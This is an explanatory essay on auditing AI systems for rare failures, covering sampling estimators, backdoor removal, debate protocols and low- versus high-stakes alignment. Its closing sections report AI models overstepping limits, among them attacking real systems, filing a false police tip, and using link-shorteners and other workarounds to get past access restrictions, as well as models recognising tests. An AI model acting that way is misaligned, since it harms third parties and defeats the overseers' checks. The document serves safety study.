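*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) also identifies a problem with how Wu and Hilton scored the methods. Importance sampling often found no input that produced the rarest tokens, so its estimate was zero. Wu and Hilton's scoring formula could not handle zeros, so they adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true rates. An auditor could not do this, because the true rates are what the auditor is trying to estimate.

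Parulekar and Liu scored the unadjusted estimates and added a new method. It reaches the rare event in stages, each fairly likely given the one before:

p = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2 | stage 1) × … × P(failure | last stage)

Nine steps with a 10% chance each would give a probability of one in a billion, and a modest sample is enough to estimate each step. Each step is a level of internal activity that comes closer to producing the target token than the last. The method samples from a distribution fitted to the network's activity, so its estimate is only as good as that fit.

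When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, the new method beat Quadratic Logit Decomposition on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates were penalized much more, Quadratic Logit Decomposition could do better because it tended to overestimate. Someone checking for catastrophes might prefer an overestimate, since a false alarm usually does less harm than a missed disaster. But an estimator that overestimates on these small models will not necessarily do so on a large one.

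### Estimates from the weights alone

ARC now aims to estimate failure rates without running the network on sampled inputs. A simple case shows why this can work for very small probabilities. Suppose a network adds up 100 independent inputs, each following a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The total also follows a bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. We can therefore calculate that the chance of the total exceeding 50 is about one in 3.5 million, without sampling any inputs.

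ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) describes an algorithm for multilayer perceptrons, simple networks that repeatedly combine numbers and set negative results to zero. The algorithm starts with the distribution of the inputs and approximates the distribution of the numbers in each layer in turn. It tracks averages, spreads and more complicated statistics called cumulants, which describe how the numbers vary together and how far they depart from a bell curve.

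For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, ARC's algorithm sometimes matched the accuracy of ordinary sampling with less than a hundredth of the calculations. The advantage was even larger for rare events. A million samples are almost useless for estimating probabilities well below one in a million. ARC reports that, with about the same amount of computation, its algorithm was sometimes within 30% of the true value for probabilities 100 times lower. Although the algorithm needs fewer calculations, the current program often takes longer to run than sampling does.

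The main limitation is that these networks were untrained, with random weights. In a random network, statistics matter less the more complicated they are, so the algorithm can safely ignore most of the complicated ones. Training can make a few of these crucial, and the algorithm cannot identify which ones. ARC hopes to supply it with "advice" about what to track, updated at each step of training, but has not yet shown how to produce that advice.

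*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), the paper behind these results, conjectures that a mechanistic method with a record of how training produced the weights can always do at least as well as any other estimator. The reasoning is that choosing what to check should never be worse than checking blindly. The method's explanation of a trained network might be as large as the network and as hard for people to read. ARC's *Competing with sampling* accepts this, because the explanation only has to be usable by an algorithm.

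The training record matters because finished weights could hide what a network does. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. A network scrambled in this way would defeat any analysis of its weights, much like the undetectable backdoors. A 2026 overview of ARC's research therefore proposes watching training and recording each new structure as it forms. The same overview says ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning such structure into advice. ARC has also spent little time on describing realistic inputs, such as the prompts users send to a chatbot.

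ARC has since opened a public contest to improve its algorithms for random networks. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's executive director, Paul Christiano, puts the chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete at about 10%. He expects that good explanations of trained networks exist, but gives less than even odds that finding them is practical. To show how far away this is for the largest models, he notes that nobody can predict GPT-5.6's success rate on a simple type of maths problem by analysing how the model works, although anyone can measure it by running the model.

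### What each method assumes in place of samples

Uniform sampling needs many cases because it assumes nothing about where the failures are. Importance sampling shows exactly what an assumption about their location can buy. Suppose the auditor draws n cases from B and finds no failures. If the weight A(x)/B(x) is at most W for every input on which the system can fail, the rule of three gives

p ≤ W × (failure rate under B) ≤ 3W/n

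For the sample of 3,000 irreversible actions, W is 0.008 if all the bad actions are irreversible. A clean sample then gives an upper bound of 80 bad actions a year, compared with 10,000 for a uniform sample of the same size. The whole improvement comes from assuming that no reversible action is bad. A and B each add up to 1, so if B makes some inputs more likely, it makes others less likely, and W is below 1 only if the auditor can rule out failures among those less likely inputs.

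The other methods replace it with different assumptions.

| Method | What the auditor must assume | What happens if that is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | The altered distribution reaches every important kind of failure | The estimate is usually too low, and may be zero |
| Copying promising replies | Unfinished replies show signs of the coming failure | Most runs return zero |
| Extrapolation from near misses | The tail stays straight and the sample includes every important kind of input | The forecast can be far too low |
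| Activation extrapolation | The fitted distribution, or the independence of its parts, holds for rare events | The estimate can be wrong in either direction |
| Calculation from the weights | The statistics that the algorithm ignores do not matter | The estimate can be wrong in either direction |

Researchers could test these assumptions only where they had another way to find the true rate. For harmful replies from models of useful size, they could do so only at rates above about one in 10,000. The tests that reached one in a billion used single tokens or other simple events in small models. No comparable check exists for a one-in-a-billion catastrophe by a frontier agent, so a reassuring estimate of its rate depends on the assumptions alone.

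A worrying estimate from importance sampling is easier to check, because it comes with examples. The auditor can read each harmful reply and calculate the original model's exact probability of writing it. For each prompt, the sum of these probabilities across distinct harmful replies is a lower limit on the true failure rate. This limit may be tiny, because a model can phrase the same harmful answer in very many ways, but it holds even if the search missed every other kind of failure.

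## Changing what is checked so that a small sample suffices

Importance sampling, extrapolation and mechanistic estimation are attempts to measure a system better without changing it. Another approach, from theoretical computer science, is to change the system before inspecting it, so that a small random sample can find any defect large enough to do harm, and any smaller defect can be repaired.

### Checking a stored file

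Suppose a company pays a storage provider to keep a file of 10,000 blocks. The provider might discard blocks that nobody reads and resell the space, or lose some by accident and hide the loss to protect its reputation. The company wants to check the file without downloading it all.

Ateniese, Burns and colleagues designed a spot-check for this purpose in *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores* (2007). Before uploading the file, the company uses a secret key to compute a *tag* for each block, which nobody without the key can forge. The company can later challenge the provider to prove that it still has a random selection of blocks. The provider combines those blocks and their tags into one short reply, which the company checks with its key. If any selected block is missing or altered, the check fails, so judge sensitivity is practically 100%.

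Their longer paper, *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, gives an example. If the provider has corrupted 1% of the 10,000 blocks, a check of 460 random blocks detects it with more than 99% probability. But if the provider has deleted only one block, the same check has a 4.6% chance (460 in 10,000) of including it. That one block may matter as much as the other 9,999, since changing a single bit can make an encrypted file unreadable.

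### Adding an error-correcting code

Now suppose the company uses a Reed-Solomon *error-correcting code* to add 100 extra blocks before uploading the file. The code treats the 10,000 blocks as points, finds the polynomial of degree below 10,000 that passes through them, and records its value at 100 further points. Any 10,000 of these points determine the polynomial, so the company can rebuild the whole file from any 10,000 of the 10,100 blocks, using the tags to tell which ones are genuine.

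To destroy any data, the provider now has to delete at least 101 blocks. That is 1% of the encoded file, so 460 random checks will detect the loss more than 99% of the time. The checks may well miss a deletion of 100 blocks or fewer, since the sample is no better than before at finding one missing block, but the code lets the company recover everything.

A code that covers an entire large file is slow to compute. *Robust Remote Data Checking* (Curtmola, Khan and Burns, 2008) instead divides the file into groups of 128 blocks and adds 12 extra blocks to each. Any 12 lost blocks in a group can be recovered, but not 13. This brings back the problem of placed failures, because a provider who knows which blocks belong together can delete 13 from one group. In an encoded file of 140,000 blocks, a random check of 1,137 blocks would catch this only about 10% of the time.

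Curtmola and colleagues solve this by hiding the groups. The company assigns blocks to groups in a secret random order, then shuffles and encrypts the extra blocks, so the provider can't tell which blocks belong to the same group. If the provider deletes 1,400 blocks, or 1% of the file, the average group loses 1.4 blocks, and it is very unlikely that any group loses 13. The 1,137 checks would also almost certainly detect the deletion. In the paper's simulations, the provider destroyed data undetected less than once in 100,000 attempts, however many blocks it deleted. The company has to do the encoding itself, because a provider that did it would know the groups.

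### Probabilistically checkable proofs

A long proof has the same weakness as the original file. Suppose a 10,000-step proof of a false statement has exactly one wrong step. A reader who checks 100 random steps has a 1% chance of finding it.

In the early 1990s, computer scientists showed how to avoid this with a *probabilistically checkable proof*, or PCP. The PCP theorem states that a prover can rewrite any proof whose steps a computer can check into a longer form that a checker can test by reading a few randomly chosen bits at a time. A correctly rewritten proof of a true statement passes every test, but if the statement is false, at least a fixed share of the possible tests fail, whatever the prover writes. If that share is one half, a false statement passes 20 random tests only about once in a million attempts. The number of tests doesn't depend on the length of the original proof.

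Polynomials can again spread a small error across a long list. Suppose the prover turns the 10,000 steps into numbers, finds the polynomial through them and lists its values at a million points instead of 10,100. Two different polynomials of degree below 10,000 can agree at no more than 9,999 points, so changing a single step changes at least 99% of the list. The checker also has to test that the list comes from such a polynomial, much as the three-lookup test does for linear functions, and that the encoded steps follow from one another. Most of the work in proving the theorem goes into doing all this with so few bits.

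The guarantee covers only whether the statement is true, not whether every bit of the rewritten proof is correct. If the prover rewrites a valid proof correctly and one bit then flips by accident, the tests will probably miss the flip, but this is harmless because the statement is still true. Missing a bad entry in an AI agent's log does matter, because that entry records the harm itself.

The prover must also fix the whole proof before learning which bits the checker will read. Otherwise it could make up a suitable answer to each question. Cryptographers have ways to make a prover commit to a proof. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) notes that compact cryptographic proofs are already in wide use.

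### Self-correction

Codes and PCPs require someone to prepare the object in advance. *Self-correction*, which Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld developed along with their linearity test, instead uses structure that the correct answers already have.

Suppose a program f should compute a linear function g, but gives the wrong answer on 1% of inputs, and nobody knows which ones. To find g(x), pick a random input r and calculate

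f(x + r) − f(r)

If f is right at both inputs, the result is g(x + r) − g(r), which equals g(x) because g is linear. Because r is random, x + r is equally random. Each lookup therefore has a 1% chance of being wrong, so the result has at least a 98% chance of being right. This is true for every x, including those where f is always wrong. If we repeat the calculation 11 times with a new r each time and take the majority answer, the chance of an error falls below one in 30 million.

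We can apply this to the 20-bit function with one flipped output, at the input z that represents dangerously high pressure. (For strings of bits, addition and subtraction are both ⊕.) With correction, the controller makes the wrong decision at z only if r is z or zero, a chance of about one in 524,000. Every other nonzero input now has the same chance of failing, so the average failure rate has roughly doubled. But the failures are no longer concentrated, and taking the majority of three corrected answers reduces the chance of failure to about one in 90 billion.

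Division follows a similar rule, since x/y equals (x × r)/(y × r). On the flawed Pentium, only about 5 in every 1,024 random divisors were risky. A programmer who didn't know about the flaw could have avoided the risky divisors more than 99% of the time by multiplying 4,195,835 and 3,145,727 by the same random number before dividing them, though this would have added a little rounding error.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

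A model with a backdoor is also right on most inputs and wrong on a few, but an attacker has chosen those few. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) use self-correction to remove some backdoors without looking for them, including backdoors that are impossible to detect in practice. They compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there were none.

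Suppose the correct answer is close to a linear function of n numerical features, and ordinary inputs are spread uniformly over a known region. To get a trustworthy answer for an input x*, the defender follows these steps.

1. Draw two random points that lie on a straight line with x*, in such a way that each point, taken alone, is distributed like an ordinary input.
2. Ask the model for its answers at those two points.
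3. Extend the straight line through the two answers to x*, and read off the value there.
4. Repeat with new points and take the median of the results.

The spot-check shows that the model is right on most inputs, and the linear structure lets the defender use answers on those inputs to work out the correct answer for any input. The defender therefore never needs the model's own answer at x*. To spoil the result, the attacker would have to corrupt a large share of ordinary inputs, which a random spot-check would reveal.

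The two points can be far from x*, which matters because an attacker can corrupt the whole neighbourhood of x* without noticeably changing the model's overall accuracy. Goldwasser and colleagues explain that this is why randomised smoothing, an existing defence that combines the model's answers at points close to x*, doesn't stop a backdoor.

The number of questions the defender must ask doesn't grow with n, whereas training a new linear model would take a number of examples at least proportional to n. But small errors grow when the defender extends the line. To get within a given distance of the right answer at x*, the basic method needs a model that is 20n times as accurate on most ordinary inputs, or 2,000 times as accurate with 100 features. For polynomials of degree d, the factor grows roughly as (nd²)^d, which is about 700 million for 100 features and degree 3. Goldwasser and colleagues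 prove that such rapid growth is unavoidable in a closely related setting.

Another method, for yes-or-no questions, covers shallow decision trees and other functions that combine a limited number of simple patterns, each with substantial weight. It queries the suspect model to find which patterns matter, then discards the model's weights and estimates new ones from trustworthy data. Any sufficiently accurate model leads to the same patterns, so the attacker gains nothing by choosing one accurate model over another.

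Both methods depend on assumptions about the world the model describes. The correct answers must be close to a linear function, a polynomial or a combination of a few strong patterns, and the inputs must be uniform over a known region. Without such structure, the defender cannot infer the right answer at x* from the right answers at other inputs. Loan repayment and the safety of a command are not known to have any of these structures. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that no such method can beat training a new model under every possible distribution of inputs. They describe their results as preliminary and leave open whether such methods would work on any broader class of real-world data.

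When nobody has seen the trigger, defenders may still have few alternatives to removing a backdoor without detecting it. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) calls this the natural response when defenders cannot obtain representative examples of the trigger.

### When a person has to judge each step

PCPs need steps that a computer can check by fixed rules. Many questions about AI systems depend on human judgement, such as whether each passage of an AI-written contract is acceptable. Chen and colleagues treat the human judge as a black box that answers questions by reasoning nobody can write down as a program.

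Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved that no method lets a prover convince a checker about every computation that relies on a black box if the checker can ask the black box only a few questions. When a computation's result depends on every answer from the black box being right, a single wrong answer can overturn it, so the checker has to verify them all.

Chen and colleagues show that a few questions can be enough if the computation is *robust*, meaning that its conclusion stays the same when at most a fraction ε of the answers change. In their most efficient version, the number of questions is proportional to 1/ε. They consider robustness a natural requirement because people make mistakes, and they suggest achieving it by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer.

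This helps with careless reviewers but not with a single disastrous clause. Suppose a contract has 10,000 passages, each read by three reviewers, and is acceptable only if every passage is. Changing two of the 30,000 answers can change the verdict on the contract if both are about the same passage. The verdict is robust to only one changed answer in 30,000, so the checker again has to ask on the order of 30,000 questions.

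### Debate: an opponent points to the flaw

Debate replaces the random choice of what to inspect with an opponent that looks for flaws. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018. One AI system defends an answer, another attacks it, and a person decides which one wins.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how little the judge may need to read. Suppose the first debater, Alice, writes out a computation with about a million steps, each combining two earlier bits into a new one. The second debater, Bob, names one step he says is wrong. The judge reads the 20 bits that identify the step, plus its two inputs and the output Alice claimed, for a total of 23 bits. Bob wins if the step is wrong, and otherwise his accusation fails. For a computation with s steps, the judge reads at most log₂(s) + 3 bits.

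Someone who checked 3,000 random steps would have about a 0.3% chance of finding a single error. Bob's help makes detection certain, provided that he can find the error and wants to win. This theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Chen and colleagues object that debate also needs two equally able models with proper incentives, one of them truthful. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that debaters who argue honestly could still disclose information in the transcript that they should not.

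### When neither debater can find the flaw

Real debaters have limited computing power, so they may know that an argument is wrong without being able to say where. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a very large number that is the product of two secret primes. Alice claims that the number is prime. She divides the possible factors into intervals and claims that no interval contains a factor. Bob can run a fast test that shows the number is not prime, so at least one of her claims about the intervals must be false. But to identify an interval that contains a factor, he would have to factor the number, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that on an ordinary computer. Alice can't find the false claim either. Researchers call this an *obfuscated argument*, and it has also come up in experiments with debate.

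In the 2025 paper's solution, Bob can win without finding the flaw. He only has to estimate the probability that each of Alice's claims is true. Alice must then choose a claim where his estimate is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If she has divided the numbers into ten intervals, Bob can give each a 10% chance of containing a factor. She doesn't know where the factor is, so the interval she picks probably has none, and his estimate is only slightly wrong. Her reward depends on the size of his error, so she gains little.

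The drawback is that Alice can lose even when she is right, if a small change in the probabilities of her claims would make her argument fail. The computation Bob needs also grows exponentially with the number of claims in each round. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem caused by the paper's original definition of a stable argument.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol that brings random sampling back. Suppose Alice says a statistical assumption is justified because a majority of published papers support it, and she lists two-thirds of the papers as supporting it. If she is wrong about the majority, she must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of those she listed. Bob therefore has at least a 25% chance of catching her by checking one listed paper at random. If she instead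 lists 50 out of 99 papers, a single misreported paper could change the result, and one random check might have only a 2% chance of finding it.

The protocol therefore lets Bob reject any argument that is too sensitive to a few errors. To measure sensitivity, he gives each claim i a nonnegative weight t_i, so that every set of claims whose reversal would change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. He chooses the weights with the smallest possible sum, and this sum is the sensitivity, ρ. He then picks claim i with probability t_i/ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting all her false claims would change it, so those claims have a total weight of at least 1, and Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ.

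The value of ρ is 4 when Alice says that two-thirds of the papers support her, and 50 when she says that 50 out of 99 do. If she says that all 10,000 steps of an argument are correct, and the conclusion depends on every one of them, ρ is 10,000.

If a claim is still too complex for a person to judge, Alice divides it again. After d rounds, Bob's chance of reaching a false claim is at least 1/ρ^d. With three rounds and a ρ of 4, that is 1 in 64, so 191 debates give a 95% chance of catching her. If every claim divides into 99 others, checking everything would mean judging about 970,000 claims.

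Bob no longer has to know which claims are false, and the guarantee holds for each question individually, whereas the 2025 protocol's guarantee against a dishonest Alice is an average over many questions. But Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box. To reach the right verdict with probability 1 − δ, Bob and the judge together need at least (1 − 2δ)ρ^d answers from the black box. For a single round in which all N claims must be true, and an error rate of one third, this is N/3, the same as the lower bound for testing a log for zero failures. Debate can beat this bound only if Bob can recognise a false claim without asking the black box about one claim after another.

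### What carries over to an AI agent's actions

The encoded file had two advantages that an agent's behaviour lacks. The company knew the correct contents before the provider could damage them, and it added extra blocks that depended on all the others in their group. No rule determines one of an agent's actions from the rest, so an auditor who has read 9,999,999 sound actions still can't work out what the remaining one should have been. If the agent has already emailed every customer's password to a stranger, restoring the original data doesn't undo the harm.

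A code can protect the log, however. If the company tags and encodes each batch of entries as soon as it is complete, and keeps the key away from the agent, the agent cannot hide an embarrassing entry by later deleting it alone. It would have to delete many entries, which a random check would probably detect. This makes the log a more reliable source of samples, but it cannot add actions the company never recorded or show that the recorded ones were safe.

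Self-correction would need a rule that connects the right action in one situation to the right actions in randomly chosen other situations. Nobody knows such a rule for most of what agents do. Asking a model the same question in several wordings and taking the majority answer is closer to randomised smoothing than to self-correction. If the agent fails on every refund in Icelandic krónur, it will fail on every rewording that still mentions krónur. Refunds do follow a simple rule, so the company could have the agent work out each refund in a randomly chosen currency and convert the result, but it could not do the same for a decision about whether to delete a database.

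Debate needs no algebra, so it suits free-form actions better. But the claim that none of the agent's 10 million actions was catastrophic fails if even one was, which makes ρ 10 million. Picking an action at random is then no better than an ordinary audit. Debate helps only if the opponent can recognise a catastrophic action, because it could then read the entire log and show the judge the worst entry. If the opponent recognises 90% of such actions, it has a 90% chance of catching the only catastrophic action in the log, compared with 0.03% for a person who reads 3,000 actions at random. Most of that improvement comes from having a machine read every action, and it disappears if the opponent has the same blind spot as the agent or helps the agent.

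The closest equivalent to an error-correcting code may be a limit on what any single action can do. If the payment system rejects anything above $50, an agent that makes 10 million payments would have to make at least 20,000 bad ones to lose $1 million. An auditor who checks 3,000 payments at random would then have a 99.8% chance of finding at least one bad one. The company can absorb smaller losses, much as the code repairs smaller deletions. This works for payments because the company can divide a large sum into many small ones. It is much harder to limit the damage from each action when an agent could leak the company's source code in a single email.

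## What a clean audit of an AI system supports

A company with a clean audit usually wants to conclude that its AI system is safe enough to deploy. The sample supports only a limit on how often the judge would report a failure among cases like those the auditor drew. To get from there to "safe enough", the company needs four premises:

1. The audit distribution matches the deployment distribution.
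2. The judge recognises failures.
3. The deployed system is the one the auditor tested, and it behaves in tests as it does in use.
4. The failures that the audit still allows would do a tolerable amount of harm.

The corrections for imperfect premises multiply together. Suppose that no input is more than M times as likely in deployment as in the audit, that the judge recognises a share s of failures, and that the system recognises a share t of the tests and never fails on those. After n clean cases, the expected harm from V future uses with a worst severity of S is at most

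V × S × 3M / (n × s × (1 − t))

with 95% confidence, provided that s and t are the same for every kind of failure.

Suppose a company tests its agent on 3,000 cases before release, and no action can lose more than $50. If every premise holds, the limit for 10 million actions is $500,000. If some inputs become twice as common, the judge detects only half of the failures, and the agent identifies 29% of the tests as tests, the limit is $2.8 million. In both cases, the audit report would show 3,000 actions inspected and no failures found.

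### Which premises an auditor can check

The easiest premise to check is that nobody has changed the system. The company can record the exact version of the model, along with its instructions, tools and stored memory, and compare this record with what is running. All of these matter, because a new tool can make an agent dangerous even if the model stays the same.

An auditor can find evidence that two distributions differ, but can't prove that they match. If the cases come from a log, the auditor can look for missing actions by comparing it with records the agent doesn't control, such as bank statements. The auditor can also compare the mix of languages and tasks from month to month, though a rare kind of request may be missing from both months. Developers can also be wrong about the basic setup. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026),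 the models in the break-ins the company disclosed had been running in what everyone told them was a simulation without internet access, but they were actually on the open internet.

The auditor can test the reviewer by mixing known failures into the sample without saying which they are. But a reviewer who catches 20 out of 20 fake invoices might still approve a settings-file change that switches off a safety system.

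It is harder to check that a system behaves the same way in tests and in use. One method is to edit a test so that it looks more real and see whether the behaviour changes. Anthropic did this with a transcript in which Claude Mythos 5 had attacked real systems. After edits that made it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, the model acknowledged a greater risk of real harm and attacked anyway. Good behaviour in both versions would have been less informative, because the model might have recognised both as tests. Varying the scenarios helps a little. In a passage Willison quotes, Anthropic explains that it expected Claude Haiku 4.5 to have silently recognised its tests for blackmail and similar behaviour, because they were all variants of three core scenarios.

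An auditor can't learn from a clean sample how severe the worst possible failure would be, but the company can sometimes enforce a limit on the damage. If the payment system is supposed to reject anything above $50, the auditor can test the limit by trying to send $51. No similar test exists for the damage that a leaked password or a line of bad code could do.

### Low stakes and high stakes

Whether the remaining harm is tolerable depends mostly on how much damage a few failures can do before someone corrects them. Paul Christiano's *low stakes alignment* uses this to distinguish low-stakes from high-stakes situations. A situation is *low-stakes* if no handful of decisions matters much by itself, and only the system's average behaviour matters, over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. The system must also be unable to quickly corrupt its own training or seize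 resources from people. In a *high-stakes* situation, a few decisions can do irreversible harm before anyone can retrain the system.

Random audits work well when the stakes are low. Suppose the agent's payments are capped at $50 and a new fault makes some of them go wrong. The auditor reads 3,000 of the year's 10 million actions, chosen at random throughout the year, so each bad action has a 0.03% chance of being read. On average, the agent will take about 3,300 bad actions by the time the auditor reads one, at a cost of at most $167,000. The failure rate doesn't change these figures, but it does change how long detection takes, from an average of 12 days if 1% of actions are bad to 33 years if 0.001% are.

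The company then has to retrain the agent. *Low vs high stakes alignment*, awestover's restatement of Christiano's idea, suggests a delay of one to three months. If the fault affects 0.1% of actions and the agent keeps working for another month, it will take about 830 more bad actions, costing at most $42,000. On average, the whole episode costs at most about $210,000. Nobody had to predict the fault, and because the company found it in real use, there was no separate test for the agent to recognise.

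Christiano also gives a formal version. Let S be the most that one decision can cost, assuming that the system behaves perfectly afterwards. Let k be the number of decisions the system makes before new data can affect its training, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is for the total loss, compared with a system that always behaves well, to be at most a constant multiple of

S × k × √T

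With 100 times as many decisions, this limit is only ten times as high, so the average loss per decision falls by a factor of ten.

The argument for this goal has two steps. First, the loss assigned to each decision assumes perfect behaviour afterwards, so these losses add up exactly to the total loss. Second, in online learning, a system makes small corrections as new cases arrive, and the total loss grows no faster than √T if the errors are a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the system's settings. The corrections can come from a random sample because they still point in the right direction on average. The errors of neural networks are not convex, so the proof doesn't cover them, but Christiano gives informal reasons to expect similar behaviour.

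He adds that the limit is meaningful only if S × k is small compared with everything at stake. For the agent with a $50 cap and a month's delay, S × k is about $42 million. That is the cost of a month in which every payment is bad, and a large company could survive it.

If a single action can lose $1 billion, the same audit is almost useless. The auditor has a 0.03% chance of reading that action, and would read it only after the money was lost. Retraining would make another loss less likely, but it can't help if the first one bankrupts the company or leaves nobody able to correct the agent.

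### Objections to the split

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (November 2026), Großmann argues that making failures very rare may not be enough. He doesn't discuss Christiano's split, but his reasons challenge the idea that small failures are safe to correct later. A system that people use millions of times will fail often even if its failure rate is tiny, one failure can spread to other systems, and competition may favour systems that drift from what their developers intended.

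Heavy use is a problem mainly if the audit doesn't grow with it. Suppose the agent takes 10 billion actions a year and the auditor still reads 3,000. The limit on the failure rate is the same as before, but the agent now takes about 3.3 million bad actions before the auditor reads one, and those actions cost up to $167 million. To keep the loss at $167,000, the auditor has to read 3 million actions.

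Failures that spread are a more serious objection. Suppose a bad instruction gets into a memory that all copies of the agent share, and the number of bad actions doubles every day, starting with one. After 11 days there have been about 2,000 bad actions, and the auditor has had only a 46% chance of reading even one. By day 16, every action is bad and the company is losing up to $1.4 million a day, which is still less than the $42 million it had to be able to survive.

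There is no such ceiling if the failure can spread to other companies' systems or create new copies of the agent. The first step toward such a failure is then a high-stakes action, even if it does no harm by itself. Großmann's argument therefore preserves the distinction between low and high stakes, but implies that low-stakes situations are rarer than they look. A company can't show that its situation is low-stakes just by adding up the immediate harm from each action.

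Christiano himself points out that AI systems could cause a disaster even in a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. They could do so if people couldn't understand what each piece was doing. In the terms used here, judge sensitivity would then be close to zero, and every audit would come back clean while things got worse. The right decision may also depend on facts that nobody will learn for years, so retraining has to rely on what people expect to happen.

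Retraining also has to remove the fault, not just the example that the auditor found. The Go program KataGo still lost to variations on the ring attack after its developers trained it on known cases. Many real systems are also hard to classify as low-stakes or high-stakes, since an agent that makes $50 payments may also send emails. Christiano says he knows how to define the low-stakes problem but not quite how to formulate the problem of catastrophes.

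### Stating a result precisely

Even a modest result is useful if the auditor says exactly what it covers. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, September 2026) introduced the Discovery Certification Protocol, which is a good model although it has nothing to do with safety. The protocol tests whether an AI research agent could have reached its result without the experiments it ran. Fresh agents receive the same starting information, tools and budget, but none of the experimental findings. If any of them matches the original score, the protocol counts this as a *recovery* and rejects the claim.

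If n independent attempts produce no recoveries, the upper limit on the chance of a recovery is 1 − α^(1/n), where α is the accepted chance of error. This is the exact form of the rule of three. An auditor needs 90 clean attempts to set a limit of 5% with 99% confidence, because 0.95^90 is just under 1%. Ning and colleagues made 96 attempts in each of their two main audits and found no recoveries, which gives a limit of 4.68% at the same confidence. They also note that if a fresh agent had a 1% chance of succeeding, 96 attempts would produce at least one recovery only 61.9% of the time.

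The auditor must fix the number of attempts in advance, along with the definition of an attempt. If an agent produces ten candidates and submits the best, that counts as one attempt. Every audit that starts also uses up part of a fixed error allowance, even if nobody finishes it. If a company wants the option of three audits with a total error of 1%, each audit gets a third of 1% and needs 112 clean attempts instead of 90. Dividing the allowance this way removes the advantage of drawing new samples until one comes back clean.

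Ning and colleagues also ran 45 control tests in each main audit to check that the agents could read a file and submit an answer. Without these tests, a broken submission system would have looked like a perfect result. Mixing known failures into a safety audit serves the same purpose.

A safety auditor could copy these rules but would need a far larger sample, because if 5% of the running example's 10 million actions a year were bad, there would be 500,000 bad actions a year.

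### A model audit statement

Suppose the auditor of that agent followed the same rules, and that the agent's payments are capped at $50. The statement might read:

> Before the draw, the auditor fixed the sample size at 3,000 and wrote down what would count as a failure. The auditor then drew 3,000 actions uniformly at random from the complete log of 10 million actions that version 4 of the agent took in 2026, and drew no other sample. The reviewer judged none of the 3,000 actions a failure, and recognised all 20 known failures that the auditor had mixed in. With 90% confidence, at most 11,600 of the 10 million actions were failures, if the reviewer recognises other failures as reliably as those 20. Bad payments, at up to $50 each, therefore cost the company at most $580,000. The audit puts no limit on the harm from emails, deletions or changes to settings. If one action in the year was catastrophic,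 the sample had a 0.03% chance of including it. The limit does not apply to later versions of the agent or to new kinds of work. The audit supports letting version 4 continue to make payments of up to $50, but not letting it send emails, delete data or change settings without a separate check.

The 90% confidence allows for error in the estimates of both the failure rate and the reviewer's sensitivity. Most of the statement describes what the number does not cover. If a company published only "3,000 actions inspected, no failures found," readers would have to make their own assumptions about those limits.

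### The false police tip

A list of incidents reveals little about rates, as a case from 2026 shows. On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks and carry them out on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model filled in a form there, indicating that it might have information about a case. According to Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic took more than two months to discover this. It told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip. The police found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

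Two days later, Anthropic published its report on unintended actions. Besides submitting sensitive forms, Claude models had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around tokens or fees that restricted access to data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic attributed most of these cases to "persistence", meaning the model worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped.

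The report does not show how often any of this happened because, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, Anthropic gave neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts it had reviewed. Without those numbers, readers cannot tell whether one false tip came from 10,000 web pages or 10 million. Anthropic's description of the real-world impact as minimal refers to the severity of the cases it found rather than their frequency. Its review was also unfinished and had begun with the kinds of test where it expected the worst incidents.

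Anthropic's figures on break-ins are more informative. After finding that its first search had missed a set of transcripts, the company scanned about 481 million transcripts. It first checked them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review. Anthropic found the four incidents it already knew about and no others as severe.

Those four incidents involved seven runs, or about one in 69 million of the transcripts. But this average includes a huge number of transcripts in which the model had little opportunity to break into anything. In the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercise, Anthropic counted actions beyond the permitted scope in nine of 43 runs, which is consistent with a true rate of 10% to 36%. The two figures measure somewhat different behaviour, but most of the gap probably comes from which runs were included. Neither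 figure measures how often Claude does such things for ordinary users.

The large scan's result also depends on how well the scan recognised incidents. It found all four known incidents, but by the exact rule of three this shows only that its sensitivity was at least 47%. Even that bound is optimistic, because Anthropic knew about those four when it designed the scan.

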